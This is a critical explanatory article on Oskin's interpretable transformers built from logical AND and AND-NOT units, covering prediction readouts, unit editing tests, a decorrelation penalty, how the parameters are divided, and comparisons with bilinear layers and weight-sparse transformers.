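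The model also did worse on LAMBADA when every head used the simple sigmoid. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from its wider context. The ordinary transformer had a perplexity of 109 on these words, while the all-sigmoid version had 190 with the sparsity penalty alone and 146 with both.

### Reading one prediction

The combined models use AND and AND-NOT values in every attention head and logical units for 25% or 50% of each feed-forward layer's budget. Oskin demonstrates them on the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the". The model continues with "worst", which it gives a probability of 0.83.

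Because heads and feed-forward units all add to the residual stream, one can split the model's score for "worst", its logit, into their separate contributions. Oskin names each contributor by the words that its output promotes:

- A unit in the last layer promotes "most", "greatest" and "biggest", and "worst" comes ninth among its 50,257 tokens.
- A unit in an earlier layer promotes "not", "instead" and "less", and "worst" comes 39th.

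He reads the prediction as a superlative combined with a negation. Heads and logical units account for three quarters of the logit, and GELU units account for the rest. The attention heads matter little here, since none contributes more than 0.77, while the largest feed-forward unit contributes 2.14.

This explanation is incomplete. Oskin writes the combination as a logical intersection, but the model adds the two contributions. The superlative unit computes exactly "A and not B", where A and B both respond to determiners (words such as "the" and "my"). Oskin says he doesn't understand why this should produce superlatives.

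An ordinary transformer can be read in a similar way. Oskin applied the same analysis to his GELU baseline and found a superlative unit that ranks "worst" second and another unit that promotes "hell", "dead" and "crime". In the logical model, the form of each operation is readable too. The prompt is the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, which may well have appeared many times in the web pages used for training, so the model could have memorized the phrase without computing the opposite of "best".

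Most of the combined models' units failed the selectivity test on new text. At most 25% of the feed-forward operands passed. In attention, 30% to 35% of the channels passed, nearly all of them in the deeper layers, and most of the channels that failed were constant.

### More detectors than names

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* raises those figures with the variance floor and the learned mixture of logic and GELU described in the previous section. In the resulting model, 78% of feed-forward operands and 50% of attention channels are classed as selective.

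Oskin then translated each feed-forward unit's output directly into words, which gave a recognizable category for 38.7% of the units. The middle layers seem to represent information in a different coordinate system from the last layer, so he also trained a translation for each layer, known as a tuned lens. Counting units that had a recognizable category under either method raised the share to 65.3%. The tuned lens is a separate tool fitted after training, so part of this readability comes from the kind of analysis that the design was meant to avoid.

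About 35% of the units still had no name. Some may represent things people have no word for, and many concepts don't belong to a single unit. Removing any one AND unit had almost no effect, but removing all of them raised the loss by 0.65.

To see how widely a layer's computation is spread, Oskin removed its AND units and restored their combined contribution along a limited number of directions. Recovering 95% of the effect took four directions in the first layer and about 256 in two of the last layers. Features of single tokens were easy to locate even in those late layers, and one unit could detect a line break perfectly. But a signal for the boundaries between clauses and sentences was spread over 21 units, and no single unit reproduced it.

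### How the editing was tested

If a unit has one clear job, changing the unit should affect only that job. Oskin tested this by altering a unit's output weights so that the unit promoted a chosen word whenever it fired. He adjusted every edit to have the same effect on that word, then measured how much the model's predictions changed at positions where the unit did not fire.

| Layers | Unwanted change in GELU units relative to logical units |
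|---|---|
| First three | 1.4 times |
| Next three | 2.9 times |
| Next three | 184 times |
| Last three | 52 times |

Part of this advantage comes from how the test works. The edit adds the unit's activation times a fixed vector, so it can't change anything where the activation is 0. A logical unit that has switched off is almost exactly 0, whereas a GELU unit usually still has some output. When Oskin measured the change over all positions, the logical units were only about 1.4 times better. He attributes the benefit to where the changes fall, not to their total size.

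A unit didn't need a readable meaning to be a good place for an edit. Edits were more local at units with crisp activations, but tended to be less local at units with nameable outputs.

In another test, Oskin installed a new detector by setting one operand of a unit to respond to "king" and the other to "France". The product AB reached 0.35 when both concepts were present and stayed at 0 when either was missing. An ordinary unit can also act as an AND by applying a threshold to its input sum, although Oskin argues that it can't because it has only one such sum. With a and b equal to 0 or 1, GELU(5(a + b − 1.5)) is about 2.5 when both are 1 and almost 0 otherwise. The ordinary unit needs a constant to set the threshold. The logical unit's advantage is that its two conditions stay separate and easy to change.

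Oskin also tried to make the model behave as if a word had appeared in the text. He took the average difference in the residual stream between contexts with and without "France" and added it in a middle layer. The predictions moved closer to those the model makes when the text contains "France", with the distance falling from 0.77 to 0.45. A test with "ocean" gave a similar result. This technique comes from work on ordinary transformers, and Oskin doesn't claim that it needs logical units.

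### Fewer contributors to a prediction

Redundant copies of a concept make it hard to edit, because an edit has to change every copy. Oskin therefore added a penalty on units that fire together. The penalty reduced the average correlation between operands from 0.51 to 0.016 without worsening his measures of language quality.

Before the penalty, each concept fed an average of 21 later units, and moving a concept meant editing a group of typically 562 units. After the penalty, each concept fed an average of 1.4 later units, and moving it meant editing only one unit. However, each unit drew on about 15 inputs instead of two, and the share of selective operands fell from 78% to about 62%. The penalty therefore made units easier to edit separately but not more readable by his own measure.

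Predictions also became easier to summarize. After "The cat is much bigger", the model predicts "than". Three contributors stand out:

- a feed-forward unit that fires on "longer" and "more" (2.9)
- an attention head that reads "bigger" (2.9)
- a feed-forward unit that fires on "more", "less" and "weaker" (1.9)

Oskin estimates that about 15 components effectively share this prediction, compared with 31 before the penalty and 1,200 in an ordinary transformer. The same three contributors appeared in his other comparative sentences. After "They will never", however, hundreds of components shared the prediction, so only some words have a short explanation.

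### What "end to end" covers

Half or three quarters of the combined model's feed-forward budget still goes to GELU units, although the abstract of *Legible-by-Construction* describes its feed-forward units as "named set and quantifier operations throughout". "Named" refers to the operation a unit performs, such as AND; the unit's operands need not have names. The table treats operations and operands separately.

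| Model | Logical share of feed-forward budget | Bounded attention heads | Result on readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 25% | none | fewer than ten strict logical pairs |
| First model with quantifiers | about a quarter | none | about 2% of parameters nameable |
| Attention models | none | 50% to 100% | 38% to 62% of channels in those heads selective |
| Combined models | 25% or 50% | all | up to 25% of operands and 35% of channels selective |
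| Third paper's model | unclear | all | 78% of operands and 50% of channels selective |

Oskin counts 18,432 feed-forward units in the last model, or 1,536 per layer. Each layer could have 1,536 logical pairs and no separate GELU units. It could also have 768 pairs, if the count includes both outputs of each, with half its budget in GELU units. In either case, every logical unit also contains some GELU.

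"End to end" therefore means that both attention and the feed-forward layers contain logical operations, although much of the model lies outside those operations. The next table shows how the 125 million parameters are divided in a combined model with an even feed-forward split. The shares follow from the model's dimensions and exclude the small effect of the quantifiers.

| Part of the model | Share of parameters | Restricted by the design? |
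|---|---|---|
| Token and position embeddings | 32% | no |
| Query and key weights, which set the attention pattern | 11% | no |
| Value weights | 6% | their results pass through a sigmoid |
| Attention output weights | 6% | no |
| GELU units | 23% | no |
| Operand weights of logical units | 11% | their results pass through a sigmoid |
| Output weights of logical units | 11% | no |

Only about 17% of the parameters feed a bounded detector, and even those are in ordinary dense matrices, where each operand is a weighted sum of 768 numbers.

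The most readable of these models scores below an ordinary transformer, although Oskin describes their quality as equal. It predicts 23.2% of the LAMBADA words correctly, against 25.4% for the ordinary transformer, and its perplexity on them is 143 against 109. The evidence on readability, like the evidence on divergence, comes from one author, one model size and mostly single seeds. Differences of a point or two could be chance, and these experiments don't show whether a larger model would still have readable units.

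### Other ways to build readable models

Bilinear layers also multiply two learned values, but without sigmoids:

g(x) = (W₁x) ⊙ (W₂x)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. As Oskin recounts, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues showed that one can analyze such a layer from its weights alone. Any output of the layer is a sum of products of input entries, and standard linear algebra rewrites it as

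λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

where each vector v is a direction in the input and each λ is its weight. This describes the layer exactly without any test data, although a person still has to work out what each direction means. Bilinear layers perform about as well as ordinary ones at equal size, so they cost little. They have no built-in "and not", and in Oskin's parity tests a single bilinear layer handled only two bits, against eight for a fuzzy-logic layer. With four layers, both handled eight.

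Friedman, Wettig and Chen took a more restrictive approach in 2023 with Transformer Programs. These learn circuits that resemble programs in RASP, a small language for describing the steps a transformer can take. The result is closer to source code, but the model can use only the steps the language provides.

The most thorough explanations come from a design without logic gates. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be exactly zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The units are ordinary GELU units, but each has so few connections that a person can follow them.

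They then looked for the smallest part of a model that could perform a simple task. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than in dense models that predict text equally well. One circuit decides whether a string in the code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and nine connections and works in two steps:

1. The first feed-forward layer produces two signals at the opening mark. One indicates that a quotation mark is present, and the other indicates its type.
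2. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

Gao and colleagues tested whether such a circuit is responsible for the behaviour. When they fixed all the other nodes at their average values, performance on the task stayed intact, but removing the circuit severely damaged performance.

For another task, their explanation predicted a failure they hadn't yet observed. The model recognizes nested lists by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and lead the model to close a nested list with too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. Oskin's reading of "worst" has not passed a test of this kind.

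Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They chose three circuits because these looked simple, and explained them by hand. Each took a researcher about a day. Some nodes still had several roles.

Later work tried to explain such models one weight at a time. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that this works for a substantial share of the nonzero weights, a far larger share than in dense models. The zero weights need no explanation because they have no effect. In Oskin's models almost every connection is present, so a reader who knows that a unit computes "A and not B" must still work out what A represents, which depends on 768 weights.
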